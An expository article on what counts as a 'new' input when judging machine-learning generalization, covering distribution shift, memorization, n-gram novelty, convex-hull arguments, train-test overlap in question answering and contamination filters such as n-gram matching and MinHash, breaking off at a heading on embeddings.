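# Novelty as a matter of degree: what counts as a new situation when judging how learned systems generalize

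## Training data, test data and the meaning of a new input

In machine learning, a program acquires its behavior from examples rather than from rules that someone writes out. A procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Spam filters, systems that name the object in a photograph, and large language models (which learn from a great mass of text to continue any text) are all built this way. Such a system is useful to the extent that it also works on inputs outside its examples, which is called generalization. People often describe generalization in terms of novelty, saying that a system handles novel situations or that it fails as soon as a situation is new. Whether such a claim is true depends on what counts as new, which the people making it often don't specify.

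### Training sets and test sets

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) gives the usual formal picture, in which the training set is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the output wanted for it, such as "cat". Training produces a function f, and developers hope that f(x) will also be right for inputs outside the list. To check, they hold back some pairs, the test set, and run the trained system on them. Testing on the training set wouldn't be enough, because a system could score perfectly there by storing every pair and looking up the answers. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), what matters is whether the predictions carry over to pairs outside the training set.

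For decades, researchers required only that the training and test sets differ, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on language systems. They usually shuffled the available data and split it in two.

A random split rests on the standard assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). A distribution here is a source that produces examples with certain frequencies, such as many cats and few tapirs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the training distribution as P_tr(X, Y) and the test distribution as P_te(X, Y), so the assumption requires the two to be equal. When it holds, the error on a large test set is a good estimate of the error on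 further examples from the same source, but it is weak evidence about the error on examples from any other source.

Scores on GLUE, a suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. But Hupkes and colleagues list many studies in which systems with top scores on random splits had trouble with another genre, longer sentences or a slightly different formulation of the same task.

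An attempt to collect more of the same data can produce data that is slightly different. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For the survey *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) ran twelve well-known image classifiers on ImageNet's training photographs, on its validation set (held-out photographs that developers use to compare designs), and on 10,000 photographs that other researchers had gathered later by the same conventions. AlexNet, an early network, scored 73.2, 56.6 and 43.5 percent respectively. ResNeXt-101, the best of the twelve on the new photographs, scored 95.5, 79.3 and 67.5 percent. All three sets are supposed to come from one source, and the networks were trained on neither the validation set nor the new photographs, yet accuracy was about twelve points lower on the new photographs than on the validation set. Rohlfs attributes this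 drop to overfitting, because developers could tune their designs to the validation set. A slight difference in which photographs were collected could produce the same drop, and the percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Memorization and generalization

Memorization is the storage of particular training examples, and generalization relies on regularities that hold beyond them. Freeborn makes the contrast precise with description lengths. Let L(D) be the number of bits it takes to list a dataset D outright. A hypothesis H captures some structure in the data if

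L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if it takes fewer bits to state the hypothesis, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, than to write out the list. A table of a million products is long, while the rule for multiplying is short and covers all of them. Pure memorization is the limiting case in which nothing gets shorter. (Compression isn't sufficient for understanding on this account. A network that classifies animals by the background of the photograph has compressed its training data too, using a regularity that will break elsewhere.)

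Neural networks can both memorize their training data and generalize from it. Freeborn describes experiments from 2017 in which networks perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, which only memorization can achieve. Networks of the same design generalized well when the labels were real.

A correct output doesn't show whether a model memorized the answer or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that contains the question "what is 2 to the power of 100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them or done the arithmetic. They propose measuring memorization in bits. They compare how many bits it takes to encode the example using a reference model, which represents general competence in the domain, with how many it takes using the reference model and the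 trained model together. They call the reduction unintended memorization, meaning information about that example beyond what general competence supplies. If the reference model can already do the calculation, the reduction is small. For ordinary text, they use a larger model with more training data as the reference, so the measured amount of memorization depends on the choice of reference model.

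### Inputs from a different source

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source whose distribution, P_te(X, Y), differs from the training distribution, P_tr(X, Y). The probability of an input and output together is the probability of the input times the probability of the output given that input, P(x) · P(y | x), and a source can differ in either factor.

In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the training images showed dogs sitting on grass.

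A change in P(y | x) is a change in the rule or the categories. In another example from Tamang and colleagues, a classifier that has only "cat" and "dog" to choose from is shown a fox. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the same words can also change meaning, since "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. The terminology is inconsistent, so it is safer to say what changed than to rely on the name. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, and Tamang and colleagues call it semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls a changed rule concept shift and uses "label shift" for a change in which labels occur and how often.

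The definition of OOD is an inequality, so it covers both a source that differs from the training data in one example per million and a source that has nothing in common with it. Yu and colleagues observe that no model could generalize in the second case, and they therefore insist that researchers state the type and degree of shift they have in mind. The definition also compares sources, so it can't be applied to a single sentence or photograph until somebody decides which source it came from. Researchers often don't check whether the training and test data differ. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that take this difference for granted, sometimes because the training data are not public.

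### New questions and new answers

All of this concerns the input, the question put to the system. The system's answer, or output, can also be new or old, and either can be new without the other.

The thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős include good examples, several of which appear in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In 1946 Erdős made his unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians have written about it ever since, so it is about as familiar an input as a research problem can be. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

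On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate who had been working on Erdős problems with a friend and GPT-5.2, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, believing it was the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397 had been an exercise in the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was solved in January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

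Failing to find comparable literature does not show that none exists. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies a community register of AI work on these problems, using categories that reflect this distinction. Among results with little human involvement, it counts about 60 for which nobody has identified comparable literature, about 25 for which such literature was found afterward, and nearly 40 that built on literature known from the start.

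A text can also repeat old content in new wording. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's output isn't necessarily novel just because it doesn't occur word for word in the training data, since a paraphrase of a training document still reproduces it. They treat output novelty as a continuous spectrum. Because nonsense is trivially novel, they keep only outputs that pass a test of correctness when they compare novelty on mathematics, logic and rewriting tasks.

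### Why the reading of a score matters

A high test score may reflect recall or a grasp of the problem, and only a grasp of the problem gives much reason to expect success on the next unfamiliar case. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are now so good at searching the literature that it is hard to tell problem-solving from search. To test whether these systems can do mathematical research, they chose ten questions that they had solved in their own work and whose answers they had never posted. They tried the questions on AI systems beforehand and kept only those for which no earlier answer unknown to them surfaced. Despite these precautions, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that a partial proof for one question soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the team member who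 had contributed the question.

Before an autonomous vehicle goes into service, its makers prepare what Hodge and colleagues call a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe within a stated operating environment. Its guarantees don't apply outside that environment. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is within the detector's operating environment, unlike a Chinese sign, but the detector may not have learned it from only a handful of training images. If the detector scores well by recalling common signs, its score is no evidence about the rare one, and whoever approves the vehicle needs to know that.

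### Seven versions of one problem

Suppose a training set contains plain arithmetic, plenty of ordinary English and exactly one word problem: "Ann has 3 bags with 4 apples each. How many apples?", with the answer 12. The seven test items below are ordered from least to most different from this word problem.

| Item | Test problem | What differs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann has 3 bags with 4 apples each. How many apples? | Nothing | 12 |
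| 1 | Ann has 3 bags, with 4 apples each: how many apples? | Punctuation | 12 |
| 2 | Each of Ann's 3 bags holds 4 apples. What is the total number of apples? | Wording | 12 |
| 3 | Ann has 7 bags with 6 apples each. How many apples? | Numbers | 42 |
| 4 | A hall has 5 rows with 8 seats each. How many seats? | Story and numbers, same operation | 40 |
| 5 | Ann has 3 bags with 4 apples each. She eats 2 apples. How many are left? | A second operation | 10 |
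| 6 | Let "a times b" mean: add a and b, then double the sum. Ann has 3 times 4 apples. How many apples? | The meaning of "times" | 14 |

The items are ordered more by how much the task differs from the training problem than by how much the wording does, since item 5 shares more words with that problem than item 4 does. In items 1 to 5, only the input changes, and the rules of arithmetic stay the same. Item 6 changes a rule, because "3 times 4" would ordinarily be 12. Even that is arguable, since the new rule is given in the question, and Hupkes and colleagues note that a change of rule becomes just a change of input once the input includes the rule. The novelty of the output is separate from the novelty of the input. If item 3 had asked about 2 bags with 6 apples each, the question would have been new, but the answer would have been the familiar 12.

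How many of the seven items are novel depends on which differences count. Six are novel if any change to the text counts, four if differences in punctuation and wording are ignored, and three if differences in numbers are ignored too. A strict judge might accept only item 6, or none, since adding and doubling are both in the training set.

The choice of where novelty begins changes the reported score, even when the system and its answers stay the same. If a system gets items 0 to 3 right and items 4 to 6 wrong, it solves 50 percent of novel problems (three of six) when novelty begins at item 1. The figure is 25 percent when novelty begins at item 3, and zero when it begins at item 4.

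Mathematics offers more than one way to draw the line between familiar and new inputs. One candidate is the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point, with everything outside it counted as new. Freeborn discusses a 2021 result by Balestriero and colleagues that a fresh input hardly ever falls inside the hull once it takes more than about a hundred numbers to describe an input, as it does in almost all practical uses of deep learning. By this standard, nearly every input in those uses is new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, would draw the boundary around the much thinner surface on which natural data tend to lie, which makes most of the same inputs familiar. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, which seems fair, but that leaves the choice of boundary to whoever is asking.

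Researchers choose where to draw the line between familiar and new inputs. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares how language models play in familiar and unfamiliar positions. It counts a position as within-distribution if it occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between masters. The "near-distribution" positions were made by playing random legal moves from the starting position and discarding any result that was in the database, and the "out-of-distribution" positions by placing pieces on the board at random. This is a sensible design that keeps the groups well apart, but a position that masters have reached 400 times belongs to none of the three, and it would have counted as within-distribution if the threshold had been 300.

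## Why absence from the training data is too weak a definition

Under the simplest definition of novelty, an input is new if the training data don't contain it exactly. Six of the seven apple problems are new by this test, including item 1, which differs from the training problem only in punctuation. Almost every sentence and photograph is also new by this test, so a system that handles "novel" inputs in this sense may be doing something very easy.

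### Counting sentences

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94.

Nearly all possible 20-token strings are gibberish, so suppose that only ten tokens are plausible at each position. That still leaves 10^20 strings. Large training corpora have roughly 10^13 tokens, and only one 20-token string can begin at each token, so such a corpus contains at most one in ten million of the plausible strings.

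In the lecture *Linguistics as a Window to Understanding the Brain*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker observes that for people, too, just about any sentence they produce or understand is a new combination of words, apart from a few clichés. He takes this as evidence that speakers know rules for combining words rather than just a long list of sentences. This inference works only because the sentences also make sense, since random nonsense is new too.

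For this reason, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), accept generated text as clear evidence of a linguistic skill only if it is well formed and not a copy. Similarly, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) counts an expression as creative only if it is sensible and pragmatic as well as novel. McCoy and colleagues studied models of the GPT-2 era, when it was still unclear whether models that wrote fluently were mainly copying. Three of the models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2 on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 passages from its test set. The researchers then searched for each n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) from the continuations in the training data and in the text that preceded it.

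For every model, most 5-grams were new, as were nearly all n-grams longer than six words. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2 to 3 percent of the 2-grams and 17 to 22 percent of the 3-grams were new, compared with 6 and 31 percent in the human-written originals. So these models kept to familiar word pairs more than people do, but they weren't assembling their output from long passages of training text.

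How much of a text is new depends on n, the length of the sequences checked against the training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate this with a corpus of two words, "hello" and "world". In the string "lloyd", one of the five letters is new, as are two of the four letter pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four. They also compared text from the Pythia models with the models' training corpus of 334 billion tokens. In text from the largest model, 8 percent of 2-grams and 93 percent of 10-grams were new. In text that people wrote after the corpus was complete, the figures were 5 and 98 percent. New runs of ten tokens are therefore normal in both human and model writing, and are hardly evidence of anything.

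Two further results from Merrill and colleagues count against literal novelty as a measure of generalization. Lowering the temperature setting to 0.5, which makes a model favor the most probable next tokens more strongly, reduced the share of new 10-grams from 93 to 71 percent without changing what the model had learned. Larger Pythia models also produced less novel text than smaller ones, so literal novelty would rank them as worse generalizers, which hardly anyone believes they are.

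### The convex hull

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 3,072 numbers each. The convex hull of the training data, one of the boundaries mentioned earlier, might seem to be a stricter test of novelty than absence from the data.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the hull to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. The hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages,

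x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

If each input is a single number, the convex hull of the training data is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. If each input is a pair of numbers, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. A new point is a case of interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

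The single-number case helps explain why new points so rarely land in the hull when there are many dimensions. A new number falls outside the interval only if it is smaller or larger than every training value. After 999 training values from the same source, the chance of that is 2 in 1,000. If each input instead has 1,000 independent numbers, the chance that all of a new input's numbers fall within their training ranges is 0.998^1000, or about 14 percent, so the input lies outside the hull at least 86 percent of the time. The true figure is higher, because an input also lies outside the hull if any weighted sum of its numbers, such as the sum of two of them, falls outside the range of that sum in the training data, and there are infinitely many weighted sums.

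Balestriero and colleagues state a threshold for N training points that are spread evenly at random through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, they write, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 10^13 points. (The theorem is about the limit of large d, so figures for a particular d are only a rough guide.)

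The claim about smaller N is correct, but the claim about larger N isn't. The threshold comes from an older theorem about whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. Because any of the N points could do so, this happens at a much smaller N than is needed for the hull to contain one particular new point. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the thresholds for a single new point as about d^(d/2) for a ball and 2.14^d for a cube, or 10^100 and 10^33 points when d = 100. The mistake therefore greatly understates how many points are needed before the hull is likely to contain a new one, so the conclusion that new points nearly always fall outside holds even more strongly than Balestriero and colleagues stated.

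Real images behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues cropped test images to a small central patch and found that the share inside the training hull shrank exponentially as they enlarged the patch. They also used a trained network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers made so that similar images get similar lists. With 10 of those numbers, 90 to 95 percent of test images lay inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14 percent for handwritten digits and at most 1 percent for two collections of photographs.

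Image classifiers get most test images right, and nearly all of those images are outside the convex hull of the training data, so anyone who defines extrapolation by the hull has to accept that neural networks extrapolate successfully. It doesn't follow that the networks work well on inputs that are very different from their training data. If all the data lie on a circle, for example, a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the training points, however close it is to one of them, because the straight line between two neighboring training points passes inside the arc.

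*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the distance of CIFAR-10 test images outside the training set's convex hull at about 27 percent of the hull's diameter, and describes the images as neither too far from the hull nor too close to it. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argues that this distance is not negligible, because a test image has to change significantly to reach the hull, and the changes affect the objects in the picture.

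Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that Balestriero and colleagues defined the convex hull of the training data in the wrong space. The study used small networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and each network represented an image by 128 numbers just before classifying it. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had found that data lying on a simple curve are no more likely to fall inside the hull, because the hull depends on the flat space that the curve bends through. But compression can straighten the curve, which changes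 the hull. The same image can therefore count as interpolation or extrapolation depending on how it is encoded.

When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed each image to 16 numbers instead, about half of the test images fell inside the hull. Being close to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than being inside the hull did. The networks usually did well on nearby images, even outside the hull, and made more errors on distant images, even inside it. Some measures of closeness didn't show this pattern for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, but those networks performed poorly anyway. Balestriero and colleagues don't defend the hull as a guide to performance either, and they call for better geometric definitions. There are also proposals for further categories, such as hyperpolation, for inputs that differ from the training data in a dimension along which those data never vary.

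### A program that only looks things up

A program could store every training problem with its answer and, given a test problem, return the answer to the stored problem that shares the most words with it. It wouldn't be able to add or multiply. For the apple problems, the closest match is the one about Ann's 3 bags with 4 apples each, so the program would return 12.

| Item | What differs from the training problem | Program's answer | Correct answer |
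|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punctuation | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Wording | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Numbers | 12 | 42 |

All three items are new by the literal test, so the program solves two out of three new problems. Adding eight more rewordings of item 2 would raise its score to ten out of eleven, or 91 percent. Only item 3 shows that the program relies on stored answers, because the stored answer is wrong there.

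Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, built programs of this kind and ran them on three widely used collections of factual questions. No test question exactly duplicates a training question, but when the researchers checked 1,000 test questions from each collection by hand, 28 to 34 percent had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most of these were near-duplicates, differing only in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, one test question is "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set contains "who played pink in the movie the wall".

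Their best lookup program finds the training question whose embedding best matches the test question's and returns the answer to that training question. They compared it with several question-answering systems of the time. BART and the much larger T5-11B are language models that answer from what they have learned, while Fusion-in-Decoder first retrieves 100 documents from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, one of the collections.

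| System | All test questions | Near-duplicate or other paraphrase in training | New question, answer occurs in training | Answer doesn't occur in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART's overall score is no better than that of a program that can only repeat stored answers. The lookup program scores zero in the last column by construction, and BART hardly does better there. Fusion-in-Decoder still answers about a third of those questions, but it reads Wikipedia during the test, and Wikipedia contains many of the answers. The questions in the last column are new relative to the training pairs but not necessarily relative to everything the system can consult, so anyone making a claim about novelty also has to name the reference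 corpus, the data against which novelty is judged.

### When any resemblance counts

Treating any resemblance to the training data as a sign that the system had already seen the problem goes too far in the other direction. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) examines ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long answers. Human annotators compared validation questions with the most similar training questions. They found a paraphrase in the training set for 81 percent of the validation questions, and at least one training question on a similar topic for all of them. The paraphrases are a good reason to distrust scores on ELI5. But if a similar topic were enough to rule out novelty, none of the validation questions would be new, and even a perfect score couldn't be evidence of generalization.

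Any two problems resemble each other in some respect, so it is too strict to count a problem as new only if it resembles nothing in the training data. Item 4 of the apple problems, about the seats in a hall, uses the same operation as the training problem, and even item 6 still involves apples. The AI-generated counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture relied on existing tools from algebraic number theory, so by this standard neither it nor most of mathematics would be new.

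If any resemblance counts, a skeptic can explain every success after the fact by finding a precedent in the training data, and every failure by pointing to some difference that made the problem new. The claim that the system "only solves what it has seen" then fits every possible result, so it can't be refuted or used to predict what the system will do next.

A better approach is to ask whether looking up the similar training problem would give the right answer. For item 2 it would, since the stored answer is correct. For item 4, the stored answer is 12 and the right answer is 40, so a system that answers 40 did more than look up the answer. It may not have done much more, since a program that stored the recipe "multiply the two numbers" would also solve items 3 and 4. That program would fail on item 5, where Ann eats some of the apples. Success on item 4 therefore rules out plain lookup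 but not a stored recipe, and it is fair to ask anyone who claims generalization which simple program their test rules out.

### What a useful definition has to do

A useful definition of novelty has to separate recall from generalization. If it counts an item as new, a system shouldn't be able to get that item right just by returning the stored answer to an equivalent one. Defining novelty as absence from the training data fails this requirement because of items 1 and 2. The categories that Lewis and colleagues used do much better because they group a paraphrase with the original question.

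The definition also has to be checkable. Two people with the same reference corpus and the same rule should be able to reach the same verdict before they see the system's answer. The rule can leave room for judgment. When Lewis and colleagues had two people judge the same 100 examples, they agreed on 93 percent of them. "It resembles something in the training data" isn't checkable until somebody says which resemblances count. Even a good rule is of little use to outsiders if the developer keeps the training data secret.

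Finally, the definition should help predict performance. A label that applies to every test item can't do this, because

P(correct | new) = P(correct) if every item is new.

Both the literal test and the convex hull in high dimensions have this problem. Every question in the table above is literally new, yet Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy ranges from 71.3 percent on paraphrases to 34.5 percent on questions whose answers are also new. But the prediction has to come from the item and the data, because if an item counted as new whenever the system got it wrong, the definition would be worthless even though it predicted errors perfectly.

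### Where the literal test is the right one

The literal test is objective, and it can be fast even for an enormous corpus. Merrill and colleagues built an index of Pythia's training data in which search time depends on the length of the text being checked, not on the size of the corpus.

Absence from the training data is also the natural test for verbatim copying, which matters in disputes over copyright and over private information in training data. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words, although its text was highly novel overall. In a 2021 preprint of the study, they suggest that models copy long passages that recur in the training data. Their Wikipedia corpus has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three Wikipedia models reproduced one run of 100 words that occurs 56 times in that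 corpus. Merrill and colleagues likewise found that the largest Pythia model reproduced 64 tokens of a software license, a run that occurs about 45,000 times in its training data.

Because verbatim repetition nearly always repeats the meaning too, Merrill and colleagues suggest that literal novelty sets an upper limit on novelty of meaning, which other scores try to measure directly. A text with no literal match may still repeat an old meaning in different words, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the text is new.

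There is also a purpose for which no definition of novelty is necessary. Suppose that m test items come independently from the same source as the items a system will meet later, and that nobody used them to build the system. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Natural Questions has 3,610 test questions, so the chance that a system's measured accuracy is off by more than 3 percentage points is at most about 0.3 percent. The formula for this bound doesn't include the distance between test and training items. It holds even if many test items duplicate training items, as long as future items do so equally often. If people keep asking the same mix of questions, 51.4 percent is the right estimate of how often Fusion-in-Decoder will answer correctly. But that figure overstates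 its accuracy on new questions, which was 48.3 percent when the answer occurred in the training data and 34.5 percent when it didn't.

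## How paraphrases and other near-duplicates are found

Lewis and colleagues found paraphrases with the help of human readers, but nobody can read the trillions of words used to train a large language model. Developers therefore use programs to look for contamination, the presence of test items in the training data. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. When comparing two texts, some programs ignore only differences in formatting, while others also ignore differences in word order, wording or even the story in which a problem is set.

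### Shared runs of words and characters

An n-gram overlap check reports a match if a test item and a training document share an n-gram. Programs usually remove capitals and punctuation first. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 counted a shared 13-gram as contamination. Many developers still use that length. The filter in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) applies the strictest form of the rule and flags a document for a single shared 13-gram. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses 8-grams but flags a test item only if more than half of its tokens match a training text.

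This method takes little compute and catches real cases of accidental overlap. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic problems in a test shared a 13-gram with the training data. The test and training problems had come from the same pool, which the original script hadn't checked because its developers assumed the pool was used only for testing.

Changing one word in every dozen is enough to get a text past a 13-gram filter. The filter also can't flag an exact copy of a text shorter than 13 words, such as the 11-word training problem about Ann's apples. Shorter n-grams, however, cause false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that each ask whether a pair of statements is true and offer the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). The options and their letters make up 12 identical words, so a 10-gram filter treats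 the questions as a match.

The GPT-4 report counted a shared run of 50 characters as a match. The apple problem has 51 characters, so an exact copy qualifies. In item 1 the extra comma interrupts the run, and the longest stretch the two versions share is 19 characters. Lowercasing both texts and removing punctuation would make them identical, but would shorten them to 49 characters, too few to count as a match.

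*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists what nine model releases from 2020 to 2025 disclose about their contamination filters. Every method the developers name compares strings, and n-gram lengths range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check on meaning, and it gives no details. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that contamination rates from filters with different settings aren't directly comparable.

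### Clean, suspicious and dirty items

A yes-or-no match doesn't show how much of an item recurs in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, measure this. They built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of internet text that lets them look up any string within seconds. From each test item they take the 50-character substrings that begin at successive words, and they compute

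η = (number of substrings that occur in the corpus) / (number of substrings in the item).

η is the percentage of an item's substrings that occur somewhere in the corpus. An item is clean if η is below 20 percent, suspicious from 20 percent up to 80, and dirty at 80 percent or more. For example, if 30 of an item's 40 substrings occur in the corpus, η is 75 percent and the item is suspicious. If 32 did, η would be 80 percent and the item would be dirty.

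Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks this way. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for six of them in three bodies of text: the Pile, which ends in 2020; DCLM-baseline, which ends in 2022; and a web crawl from January 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pile | DCLM-baseline | 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
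| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 10 percent for AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30, and the zeros before it are expected because the competition hadn't taken place yet. The 40.1 percent for SQuAD is less alarming than it looks, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the question. Finding a passage on the web reveals less of the test than finding a question with its answer.

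They also had a language model sort the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6 percent appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 10.9 percent appeared without an answer. About 1 percent were false alarms from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" appeared in a list of unrelated sentences.

Because the search is case-sensitive and exact, the zeros for HumanEval don't rule out copies with new wording or different variable names.

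### Overlap between whole texts

Jaccard similarity doesn't depend on one long match. If A and B are the sets of words, or of n-grams, in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of distinct elements that the texts share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Without capitals and punctuation, the training problem about Ann has ten distinct words: ann, has, 3, bags, with, 4, apples, each, how and many. Items 0 and 1 have the same ten words, so J = 10/10 = 1. Item 2 ("Each of Ann's 3 bags holds 4 apples. What is the total number of apples?") has 13 distinct words, counting "Ann's" as different from "Ann". It shares five of them with the training problem, so J = 5/(10 + 13 − 5) = 5/18, or about 0.28. The table also gives results for longer n-grams and for item 3, where only the numbers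 differ.

| Item | What differs | Single words | 2-grams | 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Punctuation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Wording | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Numbers | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Item 3 scores higher than item 2 in every column, although item 2 has the same answer as the training problem and item 3 doesn't. So any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase also catches the problem with new numbers. The scores also depend on how the text is prepared. If a program keeps capitals and leaves punctuation attached to the words, the single-word score of item 1 falls from 1 to 8/14, or 0.57.

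Developers set the threshold high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that compares sets of seven-character runs and treats two training samples as duplicates if their similarity is 0.95 or above. The report lists paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside much longer documents among the cases that can score low. For instance, if a web page with 1,000 distinct words contains the whole apple problem, J is only 10/1,000. A containment score, |A ∩ B| / |A|, avoids this by dividing by the size of the short text.

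Computing J for every pair of documents takes too long, since a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, MinHash, which dates from 1997. A hash function gives every n-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram. For each document, the program stores only the smallest of these numbers. Of all the n-grams in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two stored numbers agree only if that n-gram occurs in both documents. Therefore

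P(the smallest numbers agree) = J(A, B).

The program repeats this with, say, 64 hash functions and estimates J as the share of agreements. According to *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), the standard error of this estimate is √(J(1 − J)/64), or about 0.06 when J is 0.5.

A second shortcut, called banding, avoids comparing every pair of these compressed documents. The program divides each document's stored numbers into b bands of r numbers and examines only pairs that agree on every number in at least one band. For two documents with similarity J, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses 8 bands of 8 numbers to clean a corpus of old Polish texts. With these settings, the program examines 99 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.9 and about 3 percent of pairs at 0.5. At 0.8, the threshold for counting two documents as duplicates, it examines only 77 percent. A containment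 test afterward found that 6 percent of a sample of held-out documents still had at least half of their content in the training data.

### Embeddings and a language model as judge

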